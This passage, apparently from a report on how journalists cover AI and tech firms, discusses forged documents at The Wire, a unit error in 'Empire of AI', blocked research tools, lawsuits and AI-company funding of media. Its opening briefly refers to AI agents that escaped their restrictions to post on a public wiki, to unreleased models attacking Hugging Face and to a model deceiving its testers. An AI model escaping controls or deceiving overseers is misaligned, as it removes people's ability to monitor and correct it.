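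Both companies were still releasing models, however. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-6.2 a week before the story appeared. Mills's sources feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. The releases are consistent with that fear, but equally consistent with OpenAI's position that it releases models that meet its criteria and holds back the rest.

Nobody outside the company can settle the question by testing the models. ProPublica could buy an advert and the *Journal* could open a test account, but reporters cannot test a system that exists only inside a laboratory. Researchers found the wiki agents because the agents had escaped their restrictions and written on a public site. If an unreleased model deceived its testers without reaching the internet, the public would hear of it only from the company or someone who works there.

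Keeping powerful models in-house, which some of Mills's sources favour, would extend that problem to every future system. It would also do less for safety than it appears to, since unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic likewise told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

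## Stories that were wrong: The Wire on Meta and "Empire of AI" on water

When only insiders can see a system, reporters depend on documents and testimony that readers cannot check. In October 2022 The Wire, a non-profit Indian news site, published a series about Meta that relied on forged documents. In 2025 the American journalist Karen Hao published *Empire of AI*, a bestselling book about OpenAI in which one comparison was wrong by a factor of 1,000. Scientists make mistakes too, so a better test of journalism against research is whether outsiders could find the errors and whether the journalists then corrected them.

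### The deleted Instagram posts

Instagram had removed seven satirical posts about an Indian government official from an account with fewer than 700 followers. On 10 October, The Wire claimed that Amit Malviya, who ran social media for the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party, had flagged the posts, and that Instagram had skipped its usual review because he was enrolled in XCheck.

The Facebook Files had described XCheck as a programme that protected prominent users' posts. The Wire claimed that it also let a politician remove other people's posts.

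The evidence was a leaked "incident report", which Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said appeared to be fabricated. The next day The Wire published an email in which Stone apparently asked "how the hell" the report had leaked. When Meta called that a fake too, The Wire published a third story with a recording of a source browsing what looked like Instagram's internal site, a video of a technical test of the email, and messages from two experts who endorsed the test.

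The Wire's journalists were sure their material was authentic. They told Platformer, for its article *Inside the messy fight between Meta and The Wire*, that a source had shown them a work badge and pay slips. Devesh Kumar, who handled the technical checks, argued that nobody could have forged so much in so few days.

### How the evidence fell apart

One of Meta's first objections was weak. Its security chief said the address on the email was not Stone's current one, but other reporters had received messages from that address in August. Meta soon produced stronger evidence. According to its *What The Wire Reports Got Wrong* (2022), the "internal" site in the recording was a free trial account of Workplace, Meta's office software. Someone outside the company had created the account on 13 October, three days after the story it was supposed to support, and added Instagram's name and logo.

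The technical test used DKIM, in which the sender's mail server attaches a digital signature to each message and the recipient's software checks it against a public key that the sender's organisation publishes. A valid signature is strong evidence that the message came through that organisation's server and that nobody has altered the signed parts since. But The Wire published a video of the test but not the email file, and viewers could not tell what software was running. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, pointed out that a simple script could print "signature ok" for any email. Pixel Envy's *It Appears the Wire Is Still Getting Duped by Fake Meta Documentation* noted that the signature on screen lacked a field that genuine Facebook signatures contain.

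The experts' messages were dated 2021 until The Wire replaced them with versions dated 2022. Kanishk Karan, one of the two experts, learned of his supposed role when another specialist called to ask him about it, according to CJR's *The Wire pledges transparency as it reviews its Meta coverage* (2022). "I did not verify the DKIM," he said in Newslaundry's *Why was the Wire compelled to pull down its Meta stories?* (2022). The other expert also denied any involvement.

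The Wire took the stories down on 18 October. Five days later The Wire (2022) retracted them because its investigators could not authenticate Stone's email or a message from one of the experts. In a police complaint seen by Scroll.in, it then accused Kumar of fabricating the material, alone or for unknown others. GIJN's *Lessons from a Retracted Investigation in India* reports that Kumar admitted errors but blamed his sources, and that it remained unclear who was behind the deception and why.

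### The missing checks

In Platformer's *The Wire pulls its Meta stories*, The Wire's founding editor, Siddharth Varadarajan, said that only Kumar had met the source of the incident report. Kumar was also in charge of verifying the documents. Varadarajan called email headers "gobbledygook to me", so he could not challenge the technical evidence himself. Colleagues had been in contact with the second source, who supplied Stone's email, but Kumar had handled both documents. If he was dishonest or had been deceived, the second document did not help confirm the first.

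In *To Our Readers, an Apology and a Promise* (2022), The Wire admitted that it had rushed to publish, with too few editors and no independent technical expert. An expert would have helped only if an editor had contacted that person directly, because the forgeries included endorsements from experts.

Other warning signs took no technical skill to spot. On his podcast with Douek, Stamos doubted that Facebook would write an incident report about one meme from such a small account. The email attributed to Stone included "post which I will tweet about it", an odd phrase for a professional spokesman from New England. The first source had sent the incident report within 20 minutes of a request, and the second took seven minutes to produce the email. Either a real insider or someone forging documents to order might have been that quick.

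Meta's denial was also unusual. When the Facebook Files appeared, *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021) accused the newspaper of "deliberate mischaracterizations", but the company never denied that XCheck existed. Stamos said that Facebook "will dissemble and spin a lot", so a flat denial was worth taking seriously. Narasimhan Ram, a former editor of *The Hindu*, told a seminar reported by GIJN that editors should re-examine their evidence whenever a subject calls it fake. He thought The Wire's worst mistake was publishing more stories to defend the first.

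The broader concern behind the series, government pressure on platforms, was better supported than the series itself, and the forged story made it easier to dismiss. Platformer noted that the Indian government had openly ordered Meta and other companies to remove hundreds of critical posts.

It also gave Malviya grounds for a police complaint. Two days after registering the complaint, the police raided The Wire's office and several homes and took about 18 devices, according to Newslaundry (2023). A year later, a Delhi court dismissed the police's appeal against returning the devices.

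### Litres and cubic metres

Hao's error appeared in a chapter on AI's environmental costs. She wrote that a data centre Google planned in Cerrillos, part of greater Santiago in Chile, could use more than one thousand times as much water in a year as the area's 88,000 residents. An endnote showed her working. Google's filing gave a figure of 169 litres of drinking water a second, which comes to:

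169 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 = 5,329,584,000 litres a year

The local water utility had put residential use in 2019 at 5,097,946 litres, so she divided one by the other:

5,329,584,000 ÷ 5,097,946 ≈ 1,045

Masley (2025) found the mistake by working out what the utility's figure meant for each resident. Andy Masley runs an organisation in Washington devoted to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and he writes a blog that disputes popular claims about AI and water. His check was:

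5,097,946 ÷ 88,000 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.16 litres per person per day

That is less than a glass of water for all drinking, cooking and washing. Masley suspected that the figure was in cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres. In that case residents used about 159 litres a day each, close to the Chilean average of 180 that he cited. The comparison then becomes:

5,329,584,000 ÷ 5,097,946,720 ≈ 1.045

The data centre could therefore use about 4.5 per cent more water than the residents of Cerrillos.

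Hao had doubted the number before publication. In a published exchange with Masley, she said her Chilean collaborator had asked the utility whether it meant cubic metres but got no answer. They then consulted journalists and organisations that had followed the case, and she said these sources corroborated the figure. It is unclear whether any of them had a separate measurement. If they relied on the same document, their agreement was not independent confirmation. None of the book's four fact-checkers caught the error.

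Hao (2025) established in December that the utility had made the original mistake by labelling cubic metres as litres in its document. She still took full responsibility and agreed that a basic plausibility check would have prevented the error. She posted the new calculation, thanked Masley and sent her publisher a corrected sentence.

They still disagree about the 169 litres, which is the most the data centre would have been allowed to draw. Masley estimated that it would normally use about a fifth of that, because a Google site in Oregon with a similar limit does. Hao kept the maximum, arguing that there is no agreed way to lower the figure for a data centre that doesn't exist yet, and that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain. Her phrase "could use" is accurate, though the sentence would be clearer if she had added that the figure is a maximum. The unit error,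 a factor of 1,000, is established, but Masley's claim that she was wrong by a factor of 4,500 combines it with his own estimate, which rests on one other site.

Masley also made an arithmetic error, converting 3.8 million litres a day into 1.767 billion a year instead of 1.387 billion. Either figure supports his conclusion that the data centre would have added roughly 3 per cent to demand on the wider water system.

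### What the correction leaves standing

Hao also corrected a sentence about AI's water use worldwide. She had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons a year by 2027, citing researchers at the University of California, Riverside. Their estimate was for withdrawal, which includes water that power stations take from a river and then put back. They expected only about 9 per cent of it to evaporate. Hao changed "consume" to "use", which is correct, but a reader who doesn't know the distinction may still think all the water is lost.

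Neither correction affects the history of the Cerrillos project. Reuters' *Google takes Chile data center plans back to square one* (2024) reports that a Chilean environmental court partly reversed Google's permit in February 2024 and told the company to consider climate change. CBS News reported that the court was concerned about Santiago's main aquifer. In September 2024, Google announced that it would start its plans over. These events all preceded the publication of Hao's book, so her error cannot have influenced them.

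The effect on the chapter's argument is harder to judge. Hao treats data centres in countries such as Chile as a continuation of colonial extraction, and the false comparison made Cerrillos a striking example. With the correct number, Cerrillos is a much more ordinary dispute over a large industrial water user. But as WIRED (2025) argued, a plant that may draw as much water as a town's residents is still a serious matter in a severe drought. Experts told the magazine that data centres' water use is not a national crisis in the United States but can be a big problem in places already short of water.

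The correction also does not affect Hao's complaint that companies hide how much water they use. WIRED describes how a city in Oregon fought *The Oregonian* newspaper for months in 2022 to keep a Google data centre's water consumption secret. Google began publishing figures for its sites after the lawsuit, and Masley's estimate for Cerrillos depends on such figures.

Some accounts of the error exaggerate it. A podcast by Bateman and Masley (2026) is introduced as an explanation of why a bestselling book "overestimated AI's water use by one thousand times". The mistake concerned one planned data centre. Hao correctly reported Google's figure for the centre's water use but understated the town's.

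### A forged source and a mistaken number

The utility's document was real, so Hao could change the units and see how much of her claim survived. With a forged document there is nothing to correct, and any claim that rests on it alone has to go. A forger can also adapt. When Meta challenged The Wire's first document, more evidence arrived to answer the challenge, whereas a wrong number stays as it is while people check it. (The COMPAS dispute was different again, since both sides' figures were right.)

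The same safeguards therefore work differently against the two kinds of error:

| Safeguard | Against a forged document | Against a mistaken number |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Examine the original file, since anyone can fake a screenshot | Confirms where the figure came from, but not that it is right |
| Second source | Find someone who knows of the document and has no link to the first source | Find a separate measurement of the same quantity |
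| Expert review | An editor chooses the expert and speaks to her directly | Someone who knows the normal range looks at the result |
| Publishing data and code | Release the original file if this won't expose the source | Release the figures, units and calculations |
| Right of reply | Ask the subject about details it can check in its records | Show the calculation to the subject and to whoever supplied the data |
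| Correction | Retract, and review the same person's earlier work | Change the number and every claim that depends on it |

Both stories lacked real corroboration. The Wire had two documents but no independent source for either, and Hao had several people's word but apparently no second measurement. To corroborate a claim, a reporter has to ask how each source got their information.

Publishing the evidence allowed others to show what was wrong in both stories, though it embarrassed the journalists. Masley could find the error because Hao had printed her calculation, and Meta could trace the false Workplace account because The Wire had published the recording.

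Retracting a forgery also takes more work than correcting a number. The News Minute's *The Wire retracts Meta stories, Tek Fog investigation to be reviewed too* reported that The Wire would re-examine earlier work by the same technical team, including a major investigation of an app said to manipulate Indian social media. Hao's unit error gave no comparable reason to distrust her reporting on OpenAI.

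### The pull towards bad news

Both errors made a technology company look worse. Two cases prove little, but they illustrate the general objection to adversarial reporting that journalists who look for wrongdoing are too ready to believe they have found it. Ram warned editors about the temptation to "want to believe" sensational evidence against a subject with an already poor reputation.

This can happen even if the reporter is honest and checks her work. Suppose she makes 100 errors over her career, 50 that flatter the companies she covers and 50 that damage them. The flattering ones surprise her, so she looks again and catches 45. The damaging ones fit what she expects, so she catches only 25. She then publishes 25 errors that damage companies and five that flatter them. Hao might have been slower to print the figure if her document had understated the data centre's water use by a factor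 of a thousand.

Critics add that newsrooms have a commercial reason to prefer bad news because it attracts readers. Neither case is a test of that claim. The Wire is a non-profit, although it too depends on readers' support, and its journalists had been investigating Meta for months before the Instagram story.

Defenders of adversarial reporting reply that its subjects have money, lawyers and inside knowledge, and strong reason to expose mistakes. Meta did so within a week, using account records that outsiders couldn't search. Companies have much less reason to correct errors in their favour, so those may last longer. Unfair criticism would then be corrected more often than unearned praise, which would partly offset the reporter's bias.

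But the reply assumes that the subject of a story will act. Masley believed he was the first to notice the error in Hao's book, about six months after publication, although Google knew its own permit and could have done the same calculation.

It also assumes that there is evidence to examine. The Wire refused to release more material about Stone's email because Meta might use it to trace the source. That fear was legitimate, since an email's technical data can help a company identify who received it, but the refusal left readers to choose between The Wire's word and Meta's. If The Wire had described its documents without publishing any images or recordings, Meta would have had no false account to trace, and its denial would have looked much like any other company's. A company could also call a genuine document fake, and a newsroom that could not show the original would struggle to prove it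 was real.

A newsroom can reduce the problem by letting an independent specialist examine the original in confidence. The Wire (2022) said it was exploring this, with its sources' consent, on the day it took the stories down. This doesn't help when the evidence is an anonymous person's memory of a meeting, as with Reuters' account of how OpenAI's lawyers responded to the wiki incident. Readers then have to rely on the outlet's record and on how many people separately confirmed the account.

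## Closing the view from outside: blocked tools, lawsuits and subpoenas

Tests of a public website are easier to check than an anonymous source's claims, because anyone with access to the site can repeat them. But a company can take that access away. In August 2021 Facebook cut off researchers at New York University who were studying political adverts on its platform.

### The Ad Observatory

The university's project grew out of a newsroom tool. In 2017 people could see a political advert on Facebook only if it appeared in their own feed, so Julia Angwin and Jeff Larson of ProPublica built a browser extension that let users donate the adverts they saw to a public database. In 2019 Facebook blocked ProPublica from collecting information about how advertisers chose their audiences, according to The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021). The university then took over the project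 and launched its own extension, Ad Observer, in 2020.

About 16,000 volunteers used the extension. When one of them opened Facebook, it copied the adverts on the page, along with Facebook's explanation of why that person was seeing each one. The explanation might be that the advertiser had targeted "married men". By then Facebook had a public library of political adverts, but it left out this targeting information.

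The extension also let the researchers check the library, because any political advert a volunteer saw should have been in it. Laura Edelson, the doctoral student who led the project, told Congress that more than 100,000 were missing (Edelson, 2021, *Testimony of Laura Edelson*). She estimated that Facebook caught about 90 per cent of the political adverts that advertisers had failed to declare. She thought that was a good rate, but it still left a large number that nobody could look up in the library.

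Clark (2021) gave Facebook's reasons for closing the researchers' accounts in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*: the extension broke Facebook's rules against automated collection, evaded its detection systems, and gathered data about users who had not installed it. Facebook had warned the team a year earlier and offered it another source of data. The company had some reason to be strict, because it had paid a $5 billion fine after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a developer collected users' data in the name of research.

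The comparison with Cambridge Analytica is weak, because the "users" were advertisers, whose names and pages were already public. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, says in *Why Facebook's claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* that it reviewed the extension twice and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about friends. Facebook left the extension running but closed the researchers' personal accounts, which they needed for Facebook's advert library and for CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking popular posts. Closing the accounts therefore did not stop the collection that Facebook objected to, but it did take the team's public website offline.

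Clark also wrote that Facebook had acted in line with a privacy order from the FTC. Two days later Samuel Levine, the acting head of the agency's consumer-protection bureau, told Mark Zuckerberg in a letter that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. He added that Facebook had since admitted its claim was inaccurate. Facebook still had not reopened the accounts when Edelson testified in late September.

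Facebook's offer of other data was a better argument. It said its dataset on targeting in the 2020 election was more comprehensive than the adverts collected from volunteers, and it may have been, since 16,000 volunteers see only a tiny share of the adverts Facebook shows. But researchers can't use a dataset that Facebook compiles to find out which adverts Facebook overlooked.

### CrowdTangle and its replacement

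Meta shut down CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024. The tool showed which public posts on Facebook and Instagram were attracting likes, comments and shares, and reporters used it to follow election rumours and false health claims. Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* used it to automate a daily list of the links with the most engagement on Facebook. CJR's *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle* reports that right-wing commentators regularly dominated the list, which embarrassed Facebook's executives.

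Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, objected that CrowdTangle could not measure how many people saw a post. That is a fair criticism, because a post that provokes furious comments may reach fewer people than a dull one. The replacement, the Meta Content Library, does count views. It has also improved since it replaced CrowdTangle. The Washington Times (2024) reported that it then covered Facebook profiles that were verified or had at least 25,000 followers, and Meta has since lowered that number to 100. The main differences for a reporter are these:

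| | CrowdTangle | Meta Content Library in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Newsrooms, researchers and others whom Meta admitted | People at universities, or at non-profit bodies that do research as a core activity |
| View counts | No | Yes, but up to 17 days old |
| Comments | No | Yes |
| Exporting data | Yes, including automatic exports | Only posts by prominent accounts, and nothing from the programming interface |

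The restriction in the first row excludes most newspapers. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meta has pulled the plug on CrowdTangle* (2024) called the new tool "virtually useless to journalists", and the Bureau, itself a non-profit newsroom, did not know whether it would qualify. CrowdTangle was less open than its defenders sometimes suggest. Edelson told Congress in 2021 that many researchers could not get access, though reporters at commercial outlets could at least apply.

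Those who do qualify for the library have to wait. Meta's *Get access* allows two to three weeks for an outside body to review an application and another two to three for Meta to process it. A reporter who applies when a false rumour starts to spread would get access four to six weeks later. Meta controls who can use the library, but it has little direct control over what they write because it does not ask to see findings before publication.

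### The legal risk of testing

Facebook based its case against the Ad Observatory on its terms of service, the contract users accept when they open an account. Most large platforms' terms forbid false accounts and scraping, the automated collection of web pages. A reporter who breaks these terms can lose her account or be sued.

In the United States she also had to consider the risk of a criminal charge. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding the access one has, and some prosecutors argued that this covered anyone who broke a website's terms. Academics challenged that reading in *Sandvig v. Barr*. They wanted to test job sites for discrimination by using fictitious job seekers and employers, which the sites' terms prohibited. The publisher of *The Intercept*, an investigative news site, was originally a plaintiff too.

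In March 2020 Judge John Bates ruled that breaking a public website's terms is not in itself a crime under the act. He reasoned that otherwise every website owner could decide what counts as a crime. He then dismissed the case as moot, because the act did not forbid the research the academics had planned.

The ruling reassured testers, but it came from a trial court and doesn't bind other judges. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they were allowed to see. The Court didn't decide whether a contract can put something off limits or only a technical barrier, such as a password, can.

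The remaining criminal risk depends on how a reporter gets access to the data. A federal appeals court in California held in 2022 that scraping pages open to everyone probably does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2016 the same court ruled that a company violated the act by continuing to collect data from Facebook accounts after Facebook sent a warning letter and tried to block the company, even though the account owners had consented. A journalist who receives such a letter needs legal advice before testing further.

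Civil claims are the greater worry. hiQ, which won the 2022 ruling about open pages, later accepted a $500,000 judgment for breaking the terms of LinkedIn, which it had scraped. In November 2024, X added a clause to its terms that charges $15,000 for every million posts a person views or collects in a day above a limit of one million. Edelson asked Congress for a "safe harbor" law to protect research of this kind. Without one, reporters who pose as teenagers to test a chatbot rely largely on the company's reluctance to sue over an embarrassing result.

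In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had scraped posts for reports on hate speech, and demanded compensation for the advertisers X had lost. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)* (Knight Institute, 2024). He concluded that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, although X had framed the suit partly as a breach of contract claim. X appealed the ruling.

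### X's lawsuit against Media Matters

Media Matters for America is a progressive group that monitors conservative media and takes money from large Democratic donors. In November 2023 it published screenshots of adverts for Apple, IBM, Oracle and other brands beside pro-Nazi posts on X. Several large advertisers left the platform, and X sued within days.

X said Media Matters had got the screenshots by using an account that followed only 30 others, a mixture of extremists and big brands, and refreshing the page repeatedly until the pairings appeared. It did not claim that the screenshots were forged. Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive, said that only two users had seen Apple's advert beside the content, and that at least one of them was Media Matters. She said no "authentic user" had seen the pairings for IBM, Comcast or Oracle. TRT World's *Musk's X files lawsuit against Media Matters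 over 'anti-Semitism' row* quotes X's accusation that Media Matters presented these images as what typical users experience.

Angelo Carusone, the group's president, replied that the point was to test X's safeguards. X had told advertisers that its filters kept their brands away from such posts. Testing a filter requires giving it the material it is supposed to catch, and an account that followed only harmless users would have revealed nothing. On this view, the contrived account was a sound method, and X's own figures show that the filter failed at least once.

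The same method can't show how often the filter fails for ordinary users. If Media Matters implied that such pairings were common, it went beyond its evidence. X alleges that the group concealed how it had set up the account. A sentence describing the set-up would have weakened that complaint and barely affected the story. ProPublica told readers exactly which Facebook adverts its reporters had bought.

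X also has to show that the report caused its losses. In the same week, Elon Musk, X's owner, endorsed a post that promoted an antisemitic conspiracy theory, and the White House condemned him for it. The complaint does not mention this. Advertisers therefore had two reasons to leave that week, and it would be difficult to work out how much of the loss each one caused, even with the advertisers' internal emails.

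### What the case has cost

X's suit in Texas was one of several proceedings over the same report. Sullum (2026) describes the government investigations in *The FTC's Probe of Media Matters for America Is a Blatant Assault*, an opinion article in a libertarian magazine. NPR reported on the suits filed abroad.

| Proceeding | Began | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| X's suit in Texas | November 2023 | Both sides still exchanging evidence in summer 2026 |
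| Investigations by the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri | Late 2023 | Federal courts blocked both |
| X's suit in Ireland | December 2023 | An American appeals court let it continue in December 2025 |
| Suit by X's affiliate in Singapore | July 2024 | The same ruling let it continue |
| FTC demand for documents | May 2025 | A judge blocked it in August 2025; the agency gave it up in May 2026 |

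Political Wire's *Top Liberal Group Falls Into Crisis* (2025) quotes *The New York Times* as reporting that Media Matters had spent about $15 million on legal fees in 20 months. The group had laid off more than a dozen employees in 2024, partly because of the cost. Fox News, also citing the *Times*, wrote that the group had reduced its criticism of Musk and the FTC. All this happened before any court had decided whether the report was false. Few newsrooms could afford such fees, and the example can deter cautious editors who haven't been sued themselves.

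A company damaged by a false report must be able to sue, and in 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor found X's claims plausible enough to proceed. But the location of the court may have mattered as much as the facts. California has a law against SLAPPs, or strategic lawsuits against public participation, which lets judges dismiss weak claims about speech early and make the loser pay. The judge there used it in the hate-speech case, which took about eight months. Texas has a similar law, but the federal appeals court for the region has ruled that it doesn't apply in federal cases. In July 2025 that court ordered O'Connor to reconsider whether to move the Media Matters case to California, but a year later the case was still in Texas.

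The lawsuit has also exposed X to demands for its own documents. In 2024, X complained that Media Matters was seeking Musk's messages to get a "scoop". O'Connor has required both sides to disclose material. In April 2026 he ordered Media Matters to hand over employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*). That summer he gave X until 31 August to produce extremist posts it had deleted, along with related internal messages. According to JNS's *Judge orders X to share deleted antisemitic posts with Media Matters*, Media Matters hopes to prove that X knew, or should have known, what the accounts behind those posts were publishing.

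The FTC demanded financial records and journalistic material from Media Matters as part of an inquiry into advertiser boycotts. This was a separate threat, because a government agency was now helping to investigate a critic of one of the president's allies. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan found that the agency had probably acted out of "retaliatory animus". *FTC Swears Off Media Matters' Boycott Probe, Forever* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the agency promised never to issue a substantially similar demand to the group.

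### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A company can demand a critic's documents without suing the critic, because the parties to an American lawsuit can send outsiders subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 over its move away from non-profit control. NBC News reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profit organisations that had criticised it.

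One was the Midas Project, whose founder, Tyler Johnston, said that OpenAI had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about its restructuring. Another was Encode, which was campaigning for California's SB 53. A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, at his home one evening that August. Calvin said it sought his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI staff.

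Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and that OpenAI wanted to know who funded the group and whether it was working with Musk. Calvin and Johnston denied that Musk funded them. Those are reasonable questions to ask an organisation that takes a side in a lawsuit, but OpenAI could have answered them from financial records and any messages with Musk's side, without learning which reporters a critic had called. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great".

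Many American states let journalists refuse to name their sources, but those laws generally don't protect an advocacy group's records. If Johnston had complied, OpenAI could have learned which former employees had spoken to him and which reporters he had then contacted, without subpoenaing a newsroom. Encode objected to the demand for Calvin's messages, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. OpenAI's conduct may still have made former employees wary of writing to such groups.

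### Europe's right to data

In the European Union, some outsiders have a legal right to the information that Facebook denied the Ad Observatory. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act creates two routes to the data of online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large.

Under the first, researchers can ask for data already public on the service, such as posts and their view counts, in real time where technically possible. They don't have to belong to a university, and the article expressly includes people at non-profit organizations. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, and use it only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, children or fundamental rights.

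The second route covers data that is not public, such as records of how a platform recommends posts. It opened on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules came into force. Applicants must belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge. A national regulator vets each application and then orders the company to provide the data. The Irish regulator does this for Meta, X, TikTok and Google.

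Article 40 does not mention journalists. A reporter at a non-profit newsroom has a fair claim to public data if her investigation concerns a systemic risk. A reporter at a commercial newspaper would struggle to show independence from commercial interests, and neither could normally get non-public data without joining an academic team. The law therefore restricts journalists in much the same way as Meta's Content Library, which Meta presented as its way of complying with the act.

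The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, partly because CrowdTangle was about to close and the Commission did not consider the library an adequate replacement. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain public data. Meta disagreed. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers. It objected that X's terms barred even eligible researchers from scraping public posts. American platforms can still enforce such terms in the United States.

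The act applies unevenly to chatbots. A designated platform's risks include those from a chatbot built into it, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X over sexualised images made with X's chatbot, Grok. A separate chatbot is harder to classify because it answers one person in private instead of publishing to the public. ChatGPT's web-search feature comes closest to a search engine. OpenAI reported that the feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation, and the Commission said it was considering whether to designate the service.

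Designation would do little for reporters directly, because almost nothing people type into ChatGPT is public. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning comes from private conversations. Checking a figure like that would require using the route for non-public data, which is open to university teams but not to newspapers.

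## Who pays for reporting on AI: purchases, licences and grants

AI companies pay to license publishers' articles and give grants to newsrooms. Many newspapers have contracts with OpenAI, which also owns a daily talk show about technology. Charities that worry about AI also pay reporters to cover it.

A funder can usually capture a newsroom without having a story killed. An editor who knows that an AI company pays for some of her reporters may assign fewer investigations of that company, even if nobody there ever contacts her. Editors can anticipate a funder's displeasure just as companies anticipate bad publicity. The risk is greater if the funder has a stake in the coverage or a say in what reporters work on, and if the newsroom could not easily replace the money.

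### OpenAI's talk show

On 2 April 2026 OpenAI announced that it was buying TBPN, the Technology Business Programming Network, a live show that runs for three hours every weekday. Its hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, are former start-up founders who cover technology in the style of a sports broadcast. Their guests had included Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman.

OpenAI and TBPN did not disclose the price of the acquisition. *OpenAI is a drama company. Will that hurt its IPO chances?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that it was in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. According to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026), the show expected $5 million in advertising revenue for 2025 and would wind down its advertising business under OpenAI. A price of $200 million would be 40 times that revenue.

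OpenAI evidently had a different aim. In a message to staff explaining the purchase, its head of applications, Fidji Simo, wrote that the company had a responsibility to help create a space for "a real, constructive conversation" about AI (OpenAI, 2026). She also wanted the hosts to help with communications and marketing outside the show.

Simo promised that TBPN would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions, and said the agreement explicitly protected this. Coogan told viewers that the hosts could say whatever they wanted because the show was live. An owner can still influence a live show more slowly, through means such as budgets and contracts, even though it is hard to censor line by line. TBPN reports to Chris Lehane, who manages OpenAI's relations with governments and the public. The hosts also advise the company they are supposed to cover. Altman and Coogan had known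 each other for about 13 years before the purchase, and Altman had invested in Coogan's first company.

In Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026), Lehane argued that the show would be more effective if people recognised it as independent. This gives OpenAI a reason to keep its promise of independence for ordinary coverage, but that reason is weakest when a story could seriously damage the company, which is when viewers most need the promise kept.

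According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman’s OpenAI just bought popular talk show TBPN*, OpenAI also pointed out that larger companies have long owned news organisations, including the American television networks and Bloomberg News. But a general news network covers its parent company only occasionally, while TBPN's main subject is the industry in which OpenAI is a leading firm. TBPN also now has a single source of money, whereas a show with many advertisers can offend one of them and carry on.

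In *The AI Sector's Crass Bid for Media Domination*, published in *The Nation*, Futrelle (2026) compares TBPN's price with the $250 million that Jeff Bezos paid for *The Washington Post* in 2013. The *Post* then had a weekday circulation of around 450,000, while TBPN reached about 70,000 viewers per show. Futrelle also quotes a critic who thought the show was already "indistinguishable from marketing". If the critic is right, TBPN had not been providing much scrutiny, so the public lost very little of it through the purchase.

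Commercial pressure may limit what OpenAI gains from owning TBPN. Axios questioned whether rival executives would still agree to appear on the show. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched its own technology publication in 2021, and Futrelle notes that it closed in less than a year and a half. But in November 2026 OpenAI still owned TBPN and the show still reported to Lehane, according to Everything-PR's *TBPN Explained* (2026).

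Around the time of the purchase, *The New Yorker* published a long investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz into whether the public could trust Altman. They had worked on it for a year and a half and, Kahn reports, obtained hundreds of pages of notes that Dario Amodei made as a senior researcher at OpenAI about his dealings with Altman. Notes made at the time are better evidence than later recollections, but these give only Amodei's view, and he now runs a competitor, Anthropic. Kahn found that other reporters had already published many of the article's facts, but that the facts had more impact when assembled in one place.

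OpenAI's purchase of TBPN did not stop other outlets from investigating OpenAI. Investigations also take far longer to produce than talk shows. TBPN broadcasts 15 hours of conversation a week, while Farrow and Marantz spent 18 months on one article. An AI company that wants friendlier coverage can therefore add hours of pleasant conversation more easily than it can suppress an investigation.

### What publishers sell

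A publisher can sell an AI company two main rights. A training right lets the company use articles to build its models. A display right lets a chatbot summarise, quote and link to articles when it answers a user. Digiday found that OpenAI's early deals, with publishers such as Axel Springer and *Time*, explicitly included training. The announcements of OpenAI's 2025 deals with *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* mentioned only display. Publishers often receive software as well as money. For example, *The Guardian* planned to introduce ChatGPT Enterprise across its business, according to OpenAI (2025).

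The largest payments from AI companies are big enough to matter to a newsroom. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists a deal in which OpenAI gives News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, more than $250 million in cash and credits over five years. The magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith gets at least $16 million a year. Press Gazette reports that News Corp has also signed a deal with Meta worth up to $50 million a year. *Le Monde* passes on 25 per cent of its AI revenue to its journalists, which is generous but gives them a personal stake in the deals.

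By 26 November 2026, Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026) listed more than 40 deals between publishers and AI companies. Most of its figures are unconfirmed by at least one party.

### Axios and its reasons

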